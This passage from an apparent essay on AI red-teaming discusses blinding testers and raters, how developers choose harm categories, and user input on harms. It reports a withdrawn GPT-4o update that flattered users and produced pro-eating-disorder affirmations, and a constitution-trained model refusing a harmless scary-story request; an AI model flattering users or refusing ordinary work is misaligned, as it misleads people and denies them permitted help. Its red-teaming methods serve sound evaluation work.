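*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, found no average effect. It compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments, 1,153 trials in all. For subjective outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18, which excludes an average exaggeration as large as 36%.

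The two studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Trials that blind their assessors may also be larger or better run, which could hide an effect of blinding. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, therefore considers it more reliable to compare two assessors within one trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* likewise rates the certainty of evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials.

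But the trials with two assessors were unusual, because most tested surgery or another procedure and most had outcomes that depended heavily on opinion. The ratio was 0.55 in trials with the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 in those with moderately subjective ones, but the link with subjectivity was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that people who know which treatment they are judging sometimes favour it when the verdict is a matter of opinion, but that 36% may be too high for trials in general. Moustgaard and colleagues advise researchers to keep blinding as a safeguard while others try to replicate their result.

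All these figures concern benefits. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied side effects, which are closer to what a red team wants to find. Blinding the assessors made no difference (a ratio of 1.00, from 858 trials). But estimates of harm were lower in trials where the patients knew their treatment (a ratio of 0.68) and in trials where their doctors and nurses knew it.

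A red-team tester is more like the patient or doctor in a clinical trial than like the assessor, because she is present when something goes wrong and decides whether to report it. If the comparison holds, blinding testers may matter more than blinding raters. Other medical evidence also suggests that it is important to blind the people who report symptoms. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effects by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderately large amount.

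That is still weak support for a rule about chatbots. The two figures of 0.68 come from only about 80 trials each. Xu and colleagues compared different trials, matched for drug dose and several other features, but the trials with unblinded patients were older and larger on average. The ratio was also nearly the same for objective side effects (0.69) as for subjective ones (0.66). If unblinded patients were only describing their symptoms differently, the objective figure should have been closer to 1.

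### What a biased rater would do to a red team's results

Suppose, for illustration, that unblinded raters of chatbot answers miss 26% of the harms that blinded raters would catch. If people had done the rating in Ofcom's fictional exercise, unblinded raters would have counted 296 harmful answers instead of 400, and the measured attack success rate would have fallen from 4% to about 3%. That might be enough to bring a model below a launch threshold.

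The effect on coverage would be smaller. For the earlier team that could find five of a system's ten harms, losing 26% of findings at the rating stage would cut the chance of recording each of those five from 2% per session to about 1.5%. Coverage would be 39% instead of 43% after 100 sessions, and 47% instead of 49% after 200. The team would still record most of its five harms eventually, because a harm that one rater misses can turn up again in a later session.

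Biased rating is a concern mainly if the developer reports a failure rate, or if its raters all have the same reason to excuse the same kind of harm. If they always rated that kind of harm as acceptable, it would never be recorded.

### Do testers who know less find less?

The main objection to blinding is that it would make testers worse at their job. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers, who see only the model's answers, miss faults that better-informed testers could find. They can't try every possible request, so they have to rely on rules of thumb about what to type. White-box testers can also examine the inside of the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can then calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, or retrain the model briefly to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't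 show.

Casper and colleagues also want testers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the system, how customers will use it and what the developer's own tests found. This kind of access is the most relevant to blinding because a blinded tester would lack much of this information. A tester who doesn't know what the company has already tested may spend a week repeating it. And if she can't study the filter separately from the model, she can't tell which of them refused her request, or whether rewording it might get it past the filter.

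mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who audits algorithms for a living, disputes this. An audit, it argues, should establish whether a system is harming people and leave the causes to the engineers who will fix it. The author has no need to guess at inputs either, because audits of this kind use records of how a system treated actual people. But a new chatbot has no such records before launch, and a red team has to invent the requests. For testing before release, Casper and colleagues have the better argument.

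The blog post makes a more persuasive case for blinding the raters who judge outputs than for blinding the testers who search for harmful ones. Knowing how a filter works may help a tester get a dangerous meal plan out of an assistant, but a dietitian can tell that the plan is dangerous without knowing how the filter works. A developer could therefore give its testers all the information they want and blind only the raters.

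Surgeons face a similar problem because they need to see what they are doing. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which a surgeon used X-ray guidance to place a catheter, then handed over to a technician who either delivered the radiofrequency treatment or did not. This let the surgeon use his full skill without knowing which patients got the real treatment.

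Blinding only the raters still lets an informed tester bias the results, because she decides what to submit. If she wants the launch to go ahead, she can withhold a doubtful answer. To guard against this, someone has to send the raters the conversations she did not submit, or at least a random sample of them. Informed testers can also search only where they expect trouble, which is a reason to include some testers who know no more than a customer does.

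### A protocol for the supermarket

Suppose the supermarket has a new version of its meal-planning assistant with stronger medical safeguards, and wants to know whether it is safer than the version on the website. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), a draft plan from the US standards agency, divides the work between red teamers, who submit attacks, and trained assessors, who decide which attacks succeeded. Both work from the same written description of safe and unsafe behaviour. The supermarket could start with this division, but splitting the jobs does not blind anyone, so it would also have to decide what each person should know.

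| Role | Knows | Does not know until the ratings are final |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator from outside the product team | Which code stands for which version | Nothing withheld, so does no testing or rating |
| Two informed testers | The safeguards, recent fixes and earlier findings | Which version is answering |
| Two uninformed testers | What a customer would know | The safeguards, the fixes and which version is answering |
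| Three raters | The conversation, relevant facts about the user and the definition of harm | The version, the tester, the safeguards and the launch threshold |
| Engineers | The date and general subject of the test | The prompts and answers |

The testers hold 200 conversations with each version, and the coordinator decides at random which version answers. She removes anything that names the version and adds 20 old conversations that a dietitian has confirmed to be harmful. Then she sends all the conversations to the raters, including those in which the testers noticed nothing wrong. The 20 confirmed cases show how often the raters miss a harm.

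When the raters have finished, they guess which version wrote each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, something such as the writing style has revealed the version, and the blinding has failed. The coordinator reveals the codes only after the raters have guessed, with one exception. If a tester finds that the version on the website could seriously hurt someone, the engineers have to know that day, even if telling them spoils part of the test.

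The supermarket could also test whether blinding made a difference by recruiting six raters instead of three and randomly choosing three of them to see the version labels. Say the blinded raters flag 30 answers from the old version and 20 from the new one, while the raters who see the labels flag 29 and 14. The two groups barely differ on the old version, so their standards are probably similar, and the gap on the new version would suggest that the label made raters more lenient. A difference of six answers is too small to settle the question, but a developer with thousands of rated conversations could run the same comparison at little extra cost.

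Whoever publishes the results should include the table. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials relying on assessors' ratings reported blinding the assessors, but five did not say how, so readers cannot check whether the blinding in those five was adequate.

Even this protocol could miss the Ramadan meal plan, because blinding the raters does nothing to widen the definition of harm they work from.

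## How developers choose the harms they test for

Blinded raters still need a written definition of harm, and the developer supplies it when testing is in-house. Kennedy and colleagues object that developers' categories displace those that users would have chosen.

### From a worry to a launch decision

Developers may test for a harm because a law or their own usage policy forbids it, because it has already happened, or because it would embarrass the company. Some practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said they judged outputs against the European Union's AI Act or guidelines from OpenAI and Anthropic. One took up red teaming after seeing Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. An interviewee in the study by Reuel and colleagues said that companies worried about their reputation "tend to be very focused on toxicity", which already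 has a place in corporate risk management, and care less about bias.

The supermarket's category of "medical misinformation" could have come about like this. The model's supplier forbids customers to use its model for false medical advice, consumer law forbids misleading health claims, and a newspaper has just mocked a rival's chatbot for recommending a miracle diet. The product team responds with a category defined as false statements about health. Testers write prompts about fad diets and vitamin cures, and raters check each claim in the answers against a medical reference. The manager has agreed to launch if fewer than 2% of answers contain a false claim.

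The original worry was that the assistant might make a customer ill. The policy covered only false advice, the testers tested only for false advice about fad diets, and the raters checked only sentences they could look up. The Ramadan meal plan would therefore pass, and the manager would launch the assistant with a failure rate of 1%.

The rule for rating answers can matter as much as the harm category. One practitioner pointed out that a chatbot may respond to a request for bomb-making instructions with steps that would never work. Some raters would count that answer as harmful because the chatbot should have refused, while others would count only instructions accurate enough to use. If a model gave 100 answers, of which eight went along with the request and two of those would work, its failure rate would be 8% under the first rule and 2% under the second. A company with a launch threshold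 of 5% would release the model only under the second rule.

Developers know that choosing which harms to test for takes judgement. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes giving testers examples of acceptable and risky behaviour for each area of harm. The team has tested how models respond to people in distress, including someone who has lost a loved one and someone who talks of self-harm. It also says that people are needed to define new categories of harm, so an in-house team can add to its list as it works.

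### Choices inside a dataset

Few outsiders see how a company draws up its list of harms to test for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* offers the closest view, through interviews with 22 people who build or reuse sets of red-teaming prompts. They are an imperfect stand-in for in-house teams, since 15 were doctoral students and only three came from industry. Most of the 16 people invited from industry did not take part.

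Developers sometimes ranked one harm above another. One practitioner who reused an existing dataset took mostly requests for illegal advice, because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another wanted to test for stigmas, meaning traits that people look down on. His team collected examples from people and from the research literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That step would have removed a stigma that matters only in Korea.

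Practitioners also chose what counted as a harm. One deleted 100 copyright requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Gaikwad also used, because he disagreed with its definition of a copyright violation. Another, who worked outside his home country, couldn't decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the two countries' laws differed.

One practitioner used OpenAI's moderation tool to find harmful requests in real conversations, then kept only those whose answers Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked as unsafe. A harm had to fit both companies' definitions to be included. Independent researchers can therefore end up testing for the harms that developers chose, even if no one tells them to.

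Developers can also collect conversations first and sort them into categories of harm afterwards. One practitioner did this with discussions from an online forum whose members were trying to manipulate a chatbot, and arrived at six types of risk. This method can reveal harms that nobody expected, but the categories depend on who does the sorting.

None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though several said such experts would help. One gave the example of poison gas instructions, which only a specialist can check for accuracy.

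### How the wording changes the result

Two developers who choose the same harm can get different results because they describe it differently. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some instructions did not define what counted as harmful, while others listed many categories with criteria for each.

To measure the effect, the researchers took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version said only "physical harm", the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making ricin, a poison. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from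 each set and tried them on five target models, and another model judged the answers.

For physical harm, 14.6% of attacks succeeded with the broadest wording and 12.5% with the narrowest. The drop was much larger for GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, from 13.9% to 5.3%. The researchers think that asking for ricin by name sets off a refusal, while vaguer requests do not. A developer could therefore report a lower failure rate for the same model just by narrowing the category to its most notorious example. For psychological harm, however, attacks succeeded most often with the narrowest wording.

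Instructions that defined the harm produced fewer successful attacks than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%), while instructions with examples produced more than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). These two comparisons are weaker because the researchers compared instructions that already had definitions or examples with ones that didn't, rather than adding or removing them. With only five original instructions, some other difference between them could explain the results.

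The testers were also software, and people may respond differently to the same wording. The paper concludes that coverage is largely a design decision, but its experiment counted successful attacks, not the number of different harms. The results are better evidence that failure rates from differently worded tests aren't comparable.

### Two lists side by side

Published lists of AI harms overlap a good deal but group the harms differently. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) identifies seven types of risk that recur in these lists, drawing partly on work by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Reuel and colleagues use a different set of seven, from a group led by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds AI models. Both are research lists, so a company would have to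 turn either one into its own test plan.

The first list puts hate speech in the same category as discrimination and exclusion. Solaiman's group puts hate speech under "sensitive content" and has separate categories for bias and for systems that work less well for some groups than others. If a chatbot never insults anyone but gives worse answers in Yoruba than in English, a good score on slurs could hide the problem under the first list, because both belong to the same category. The problem would get its own score under the second list. However, none of the second list's seven categories is misinformation, which is a whole category on the first.

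Neither list has a category for advice that is generally true but dangerous for the person who asked. A rater could stretch "misleading information" on the first list or "worse service for a particular group" on the second to cover the Ramadan plan, but a tester reading either list for ideas would be unlikely to think of it.

### A school's version of misinformation

Kennedy and Vargas Campos think lists like these are "essential starting points" but too general to use as they stand. They argue that whether something does harm, and how much, depends on the norms of the place where it happens. Some places, such as schools, have norms that differ from those of the surrounding society. A list has to account for these norms before anyone can test with it.

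Kennedy and Vargas Campos distinguish two ways of adapting a general list of harms to a community. In translation, specialists restate the categories in local terms. In vernacularization, the community itself reworks the list to fit its own values. The second term comes from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it for people adapting international human rights to their own circumstances. Kennedy and Vargas Campos prefer vernacularization because a specialist may carry over a category without noticing that it means something different to the community.

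Their example is misinformation in education. The general definition covers false, low-quality or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. They argue that such information does extra damage in schools, which depend on trust between pupils and teachers, on pupils learning from one another, and on an understanding that pupils can make mistakes in class without those mistakes becoming public. They rename the category "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and extend it to answers that reflect reasoning that experts have rejected. They say a pupil may fail a class because an AI tutor taught her something false or an AI system marked her work wrongly, and the teacher may get the blame.

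This would give a red team new tests to try. A tester with the general definition might ask a tutoring system for false facts. With the school version, she could also submit a correct essay in an unusual style to see whether the system marks it down. Other entries are less useful to her because no rater can tell from one conversation whether a pupil has a "reduced capacity to contribute to social transformation".

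The example also falls short of Kennedy and Vargas Campos's own standard, which is that communities must drive vernacularization. They derived the school categories themselves, from theories of education, and offer them only as one plausible result. Nobody has yet shown that teachers and pupils would write the same list, or that testers who used it would find more harms. Kennedy and Vargas Campos acknowledge that the process takes time and money, and that some communities may not want to take part after bad experiences with researchers.

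A compromise that takes less work is to keep the general list and let local speakers apply it. For the dataset in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), annotators received a set of harm categories and marked each prompt as a local or a universal harm. Under the guidelines, a request for bomb-making instructions is universal. A mother's question about keeping her "little monkey" healthy is local, because the endearment is very offensive in Persian. An English-speaking team would be unlikely to think of that example. But the annotators started from categories that someone else had chosen, so Kennedy and Vargas Campos would probably call this approach translation.

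### What developers choose to report

Reuel and colleagues looked at which harms developers write about when they release a model. They collected 186 release reports and 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored how much detail each gave on the seven dimensions from Solaiman's group. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64.

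Many release reports left out whole dimensions.

| Dimension | Release reports with nothing on it | Could a tester expose it by chatting? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | Yes |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | Yes, by comparing answers |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | Yes |
| Privacy | 83% | Yes |
| Financial cost | 54% | No |
| Environmental cost | 59% | No |
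| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | No |

Red teaming can't find some harms, such as those in the last three rows, however good the red team's list is. For example, testers can't learn how much electricity a data centre uses by prompting a model. Developers alone hold much of the information needed to report on these harms, and the study found no third-party evaluations of working conditions.

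The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 also exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. A release report scored 0 for every dimension it skipped, but third-party sources were included because they had evaluated at least one dimension, and skipping the others did not lower their scores. The third-party papers that the researchers found by searching also had to be peer-reviewed, and reviewers tend to require a detailed description of the method.

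In the study's figures, the release reports alone average about 0.56, and the 0.77 appears to include results that developers published later. A fairer comparison counts only the dimensions that a release report mentioned, which raises the average to about 1.7. By this measure, developers still gave less detail than outsiders, but roughly half of the gap comes from dimensions that the release reports didn't mention.

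Even the fairer figure measures only what developers report, and they may test for a harm without publishing the result. The study also left out biosecurity, which developers might reasonably prioritize, and covered general-purpose models rather than finished products. The decline the researchers describe may not have lasted. The average for release reports fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 0.66 in the third, while the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so the recovery could be due to chance, and reporting on environmental impact kept falling.

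The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025, and their answers help explain why some harms go unreported. One, from a commercial developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias gets reasonable consideration but is "not a priority right now", and that the company downplays it because of the political climate. Another said firms avoid reporting environmental impacts for fear of looking bad. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but they do show that developers can neglect a harm for reasons unrelated to its severity.

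### What a fixed list is good for

Developers have good reason to settle their categories before they test. If the supermarket tests each new version of its assistant against the same categories, with the same prompts and rating rules, it can tell whether the assistant is improving. With new categories each time, a rise in failures might only mean that testers had counted more kinds of failure. Several practitioners in the interview study reused old datasets so they could compare their results fairly with earlier work.

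Categories tied to a usage policy also make findings easier to act on. When a tester shows that the assistant breaks a written rule, the engineers know what to fix and the manager has grounds to delay the launch. A complaint that an answer "felt wrong" may be just as justified, but someone first has to work out what rule the assistant should have followed.

A list also lets a developer focus its testing on the most severe harms. Few people would want a red team to spend as long on rudeness as on poisons, even if users complain about rudeness far more often. Users may never mention the most severe harms, since most will never ask a chatbot how to make ricin.

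These arguments support having a fixed list, but not having the developer write it alone. Tests based on a list that teachers drew up beforehand would be just as repeatable. The developer needs a say in the rules because it has to enforce them, but it could still take proposals from outside. It also can't judge how severe a harm is until someone has named it. The supermarket would probably have ranked dangerously low blood sugar above fad diets if anyone had suggested it.

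The criticism therefore applies when testers have no way to report a harm that fits none of the listed categories. It also applies when developers choose categories based on fear of embarrassment or political pressure, which the interviews suggest happens at some companies. The problem can spread when outside researchers borrow a developer's categories or classifiers, because their results will then seem to confirm that the list was complete.

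A category can be sound even if a developer wrote it. The supermarket could keep "medical misinformation" as a category for comparing versions and also let testers describe any other problem in their own words. Someone outside the product team could read those reports each month and decide whether a new category is needed. The benefit would depend on how often testers report harms missing from the developer's list.

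## Harms that users name and developers' lists omit

A customer who complains that a supermarket's AI assistant "nearly put me in hospital" may have found a harm that the developer's list omits, or she may be describing a listed one, such as medical misinformation, in her own words. The developer only has to learn users' vocabulary if they mostly restate listed harms, but needs their help to write the list if they often name harms that fit no category.

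Researchers have some reason to think users notice harms that experts overlook. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues from case studies that people can use their own experience to recognise faults that appear only in daily use. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that experts may not know where to look, or may not recognise a harmful behaviour when they see it outside the setting where it does damage. Finding out whether users name different harms requires comparing what they say with an existing list.

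### Audits by people without technical training

For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity. Experts had already audited the program, so the researchers could compare the two sets of findings.

*A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the procedure. Each participant rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The IndieLabel tool then used the individual labels in Perspective's training data to predict how that person would rate a much larger set. The participant chose a topic from a menu or typed in words to define a new one, looked at comments where Perspective's score differed from the participant's predicted rating, and wrote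 a report for the developer. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

The participants found the same kinds of faults as the experts, and some others. Perspective missed veiled hate, wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and flagged too many comments on sensitive topics such as race and sexual assault. Stanford HAI presents these extra findings as new, but Lam and colleagues call them only "underreported".

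Most of these findings refine an existing category. IndieLabel showed people where they disagreed with a toxicity score, so they could find comments that were scored wrongly but had no way to report a fault unrelated to toxicity. The wrongly flagged comments come closest to a separate harm. If a website deletes a woman's description of an assault because of its toxicity score, the deletion harms the writer, while a toxicity category exists to protect readers. The researchers compared their participants with earlier audits, not with experts using IndieLabel, so experts might also have found more with the same tool.

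### Rules from eight focus groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbot rules from members of the public with rules that developers had written. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited 44 people in the United States for focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

Participants read six to nine sample conversations with a chatbot and rated how appropriate its answers were. They discussed the samples for 90 minutes, then rated them again. Two researchers turned participants' objections into rules. When one participant said an answer seemed "judgmental and mean", for example, the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Outside specialists checked the rules against what participants had said.

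This produced 38 rules, which the researchers sorted into ten themes along with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set of rules that fell under six of those themes.

| Theme | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm, such as threats or stereotypes | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
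| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility, such as not making assumptions about the user | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Some of these gaps come from the method. The researchers left out the most toxic conversations to spare the participants, who then had less reason to ask for rules against threats. Sorting the rules into themes also created an apparent gap. The researchers classified a focus-group rule against ethnic prejudice as impartiality. Anthropic's rules also oppose discrimination, but the researchers recorded no impartiality rules for Claude, so they must have put those rules under other themes. The table therefore makes users and developers look different when they named much the same harm.

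Describing a familiar harm in a community's own terms can change what testers try. Both the focus groups and the developers worried about chatbots giving unqualified advice. In one sample, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that five years of work mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant objected that such an answer could put someone off higher education. A tester with a general rule about financial advice would probably ask for investment tips, while one who had heard this objection might pose as someone with little money to see whether the chatbot discouraged them from applying.

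### A constitution put to the vote

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's constitution with one drawn from the views of 1,002 American adults. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

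Software split the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Statements had to score above about 0.72 to be kept. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85% support. One with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.67 and be dropped.

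About half the ideas in the public constitution matched ideas in Anthropic's, though that figure depends on how strictly the researchers matched them. For instance, they counted the public's rule against sexual harassment as a match for Anthropic's general rule against harassing answers, but called it a borderline case.

The public asked for balanced information and for answers that suit people with disabilities, and Anthropic's list had no close match for either. Anthropic's list included principles that the public constitution lacked, such as one on whether an answer would be suitable for children and one against giving the impression of medical authority. The public did consider a related statement, one of the researchers' 21 starter statements, which said an AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. Nothing like it appears in the final constitution, presumably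 because too few people agreed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a large bloc of like-minded voters from being outvoted, but it does less for a few people scattered across both groups. For example, a statement that a chatbot should take religious fasting into account would score 0.64 if 80% of each group agreed and the other 20%, who had never fasted, pressed "pass". The statement would fail even though nobody voted against it.

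People put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic had, both in focus groups and in an online vote. Because these methods are very different, the two results together are better evidence than either alone that developers had neglected something the public cares about. However, both studies took place in the United States, and participants were asked how a chatbot should behave, which is a broader question than what harm it does.

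Huang and colleagues also trained a model on each constitution. The one trained on the public version gave less biased answers in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language. Both models date from the time of Claude Instant 1.2, released in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Developers who add a user's concern to a constitution therefore still need to test whether the model acts on it.

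### Reasons that the rating form left out

Raters can also object to an output on grounds that their instructions don't mention. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them. The prompts came from a public collection of attempts to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Each person rated how harmful about 50 images were and said whether they were biased, sexual or violent. Comments were optional, and the raters left 5,372, about one for every six ratings.

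Many comments gave reasons outside those categories. Raters mentioned fear 233 times. Some found distorted faces disturbing, and others objected when an image did not match its prompt. Some also judged the prompt, although their instructions were to concentrate on the image. One wrote that an image was harmless but that its prompt definitely was not.

The comments on fear are weak evidence of missing categories. Nearly half were about violent images, so those raters were describing how a listed harm made them feel. The next largest group was about images that raters had marked as not harmful, and an image can be frightening without being harmful.

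Distorted faces are a better example, because developers usually treat them as a fault in image quality and would not look for them in a safety test. Raters disagreed about these too, and one called a face "a bit" distorted and "not harmful at all". Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many harmful images a developer would have missed without the comments, and a third of the raters left none. They consider policy-based categories essential for regulation and product design, and recommend using comments alongside them.

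### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company's tests covered and how it decided to launch the update.

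Automated tests measured skills such as math and coding, personality, and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of people in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how they used it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks".

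The automated results for the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy by name. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

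Users noticed the problem within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

User ratings also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it believes this weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published earlier, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback. Asking users whether they like an answer is therefore a poor substitute for asking what harm it did.

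Averages can hide the harm as well. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in distress, and users approve of 70% of the old model's answers. If approval of the new model rises to 73% in ordinary conversations but falls to 40% among people in distress, overall approval still rises to 72.7%. People in distress may also approve of flattery, which would make the harm harder to see.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the failure, so they do not show how well the new tests work.

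### Which criticism fits the case

The sycophantic update supports a narrower form of Kennedy and colleagues' criticism of developers' categories. It shows that a harm can appear in a developer's principles and still be missing from the list that its testers and managers work from. OpenAI did not need users to name the harm, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had not turned that rule into a launch test.

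The case provides less evidence about diversity. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, which suggests a fairly uniform group. Some of them still sensed the problem. The users in the A/B test were probably more varied, but their ratings favored the faulty model. A more diverse group of testers might have named the fault more precisely, but OpenAI's account offers no evidence either way.

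There is no sign that poor blinding caused the failure. The testers who noticed a change in tone had presumably used the earlier version, so hiding the model's entire history from them might have made the change harder to spot.

The managers' decision mattered at least as much as the missing category. The supermarket's open comment box would have done little good here, because the managers heard the testers' doubts but gave more weight to measured results when deciding on the launch. They might have found those doubts harder to overrule if the harm had been a named category with a failure rate.

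### Objections to categories from users

Users can't report a harm that they don't notice. Someone who gets biased advice may never see what the chatbot tells other people, and someone it flatters for months may not realise that her judgement has suffered. Almost no one will witness a very rare disaster. The focus groups did not raise the long-term dangers of AI that appear in Anthropic's rules.

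For such harms, as with ricin, developers still need categories of their own. Better tools can help with some of the other harms. IndieLabel let each participant look across thousands of comments for patterns that no one could see from personal use alone. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a more recent system for communities that want to evaluate language models, collects real conversations and records what each user was trying to do and how they thought it turned out. These records could expose failures that don't show in the text, although users can misjudge their own conversations.

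Complaints also over-represent harms to the people most likely to complain. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes three cases in which Twitter users investigated an algorithm together. Most participants posted only one tweet, but others spread the word until the company or a public authority audited the system. A harm to people with few followers might never have led to an audit.

This objection is serious if a developer uses complaints to estimate how common a harm is, but much less so if it uses them to discover harms. One complaint is enough to suggest a category, and the developer can then measure the harm with its own tests.

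Developers can also approach people who would never complain. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, although they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and could not match by race. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) warns that the crowdwork platforms companies often use for user audits may not give the best results. It instead describes auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai'i to suit the harms that this community faces.

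Users also disagree with one another. Some participants who audited Perspective objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, but their participants voted on general principles. The researchers acknowledge that people who agree a chatbot should be fair may still disagree about whether a particular answer is fair.

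Such disagreements make it harder to rate an answer, but a developer can still include the harm on its list. The failure rate would depend on the definition, as with the bomb-making instructions that would never work, but the developer could publish the rate under each definition.

The last objection is that some complaints are too vague to test. Under the public constitution, the model should give answers that are "most worthwhile" and "least scary". The model trained on it refused a user's request for a scary story about death, so a vague rule can also make a system less useful. Other requests are specific, but the model can't carry them out. Huang and colleagues dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a written principle can't give a model the means to do so.

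Developers can make some vague complaints testable by asking users for examples. For others, they may have to rely on human judgement, as OpenAI promised to do when it said such evidence could block a launch.

### Turning a complaint into a test

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, gives examples a developer could use. It complains that ChatGPT calls users brilliant, visionary and even divine, and quotes the model telling someone to stop thinking and just listen. The writer rejects OpenAI's talk of improving the model's personality and calls the behaviour manipulation.

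A rater can't tell from one answer whether a model is manipulating someone, so the developer has to find a behaviour that the rater can observe. Undeserved praise is a good candidate, but raters would disagree about how much praise an idea deserves. They could more easily check whether the model hides bad news from the person who needs it.

The developer could write 200 business plans, each with one serious and obvious flaw, such as costs that exceed the highest possible income. A tester submits each plan twice in separate conversations, once as her own and once as a stranger's. Blinded raters check whether each answer mentions the flaw. The category might be called "withholding criticism to please the user", and its failure rate would be

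failure rate = flaws mentioned only to the stranger's critic ÷ all flaws mentioned to the stranger's critic

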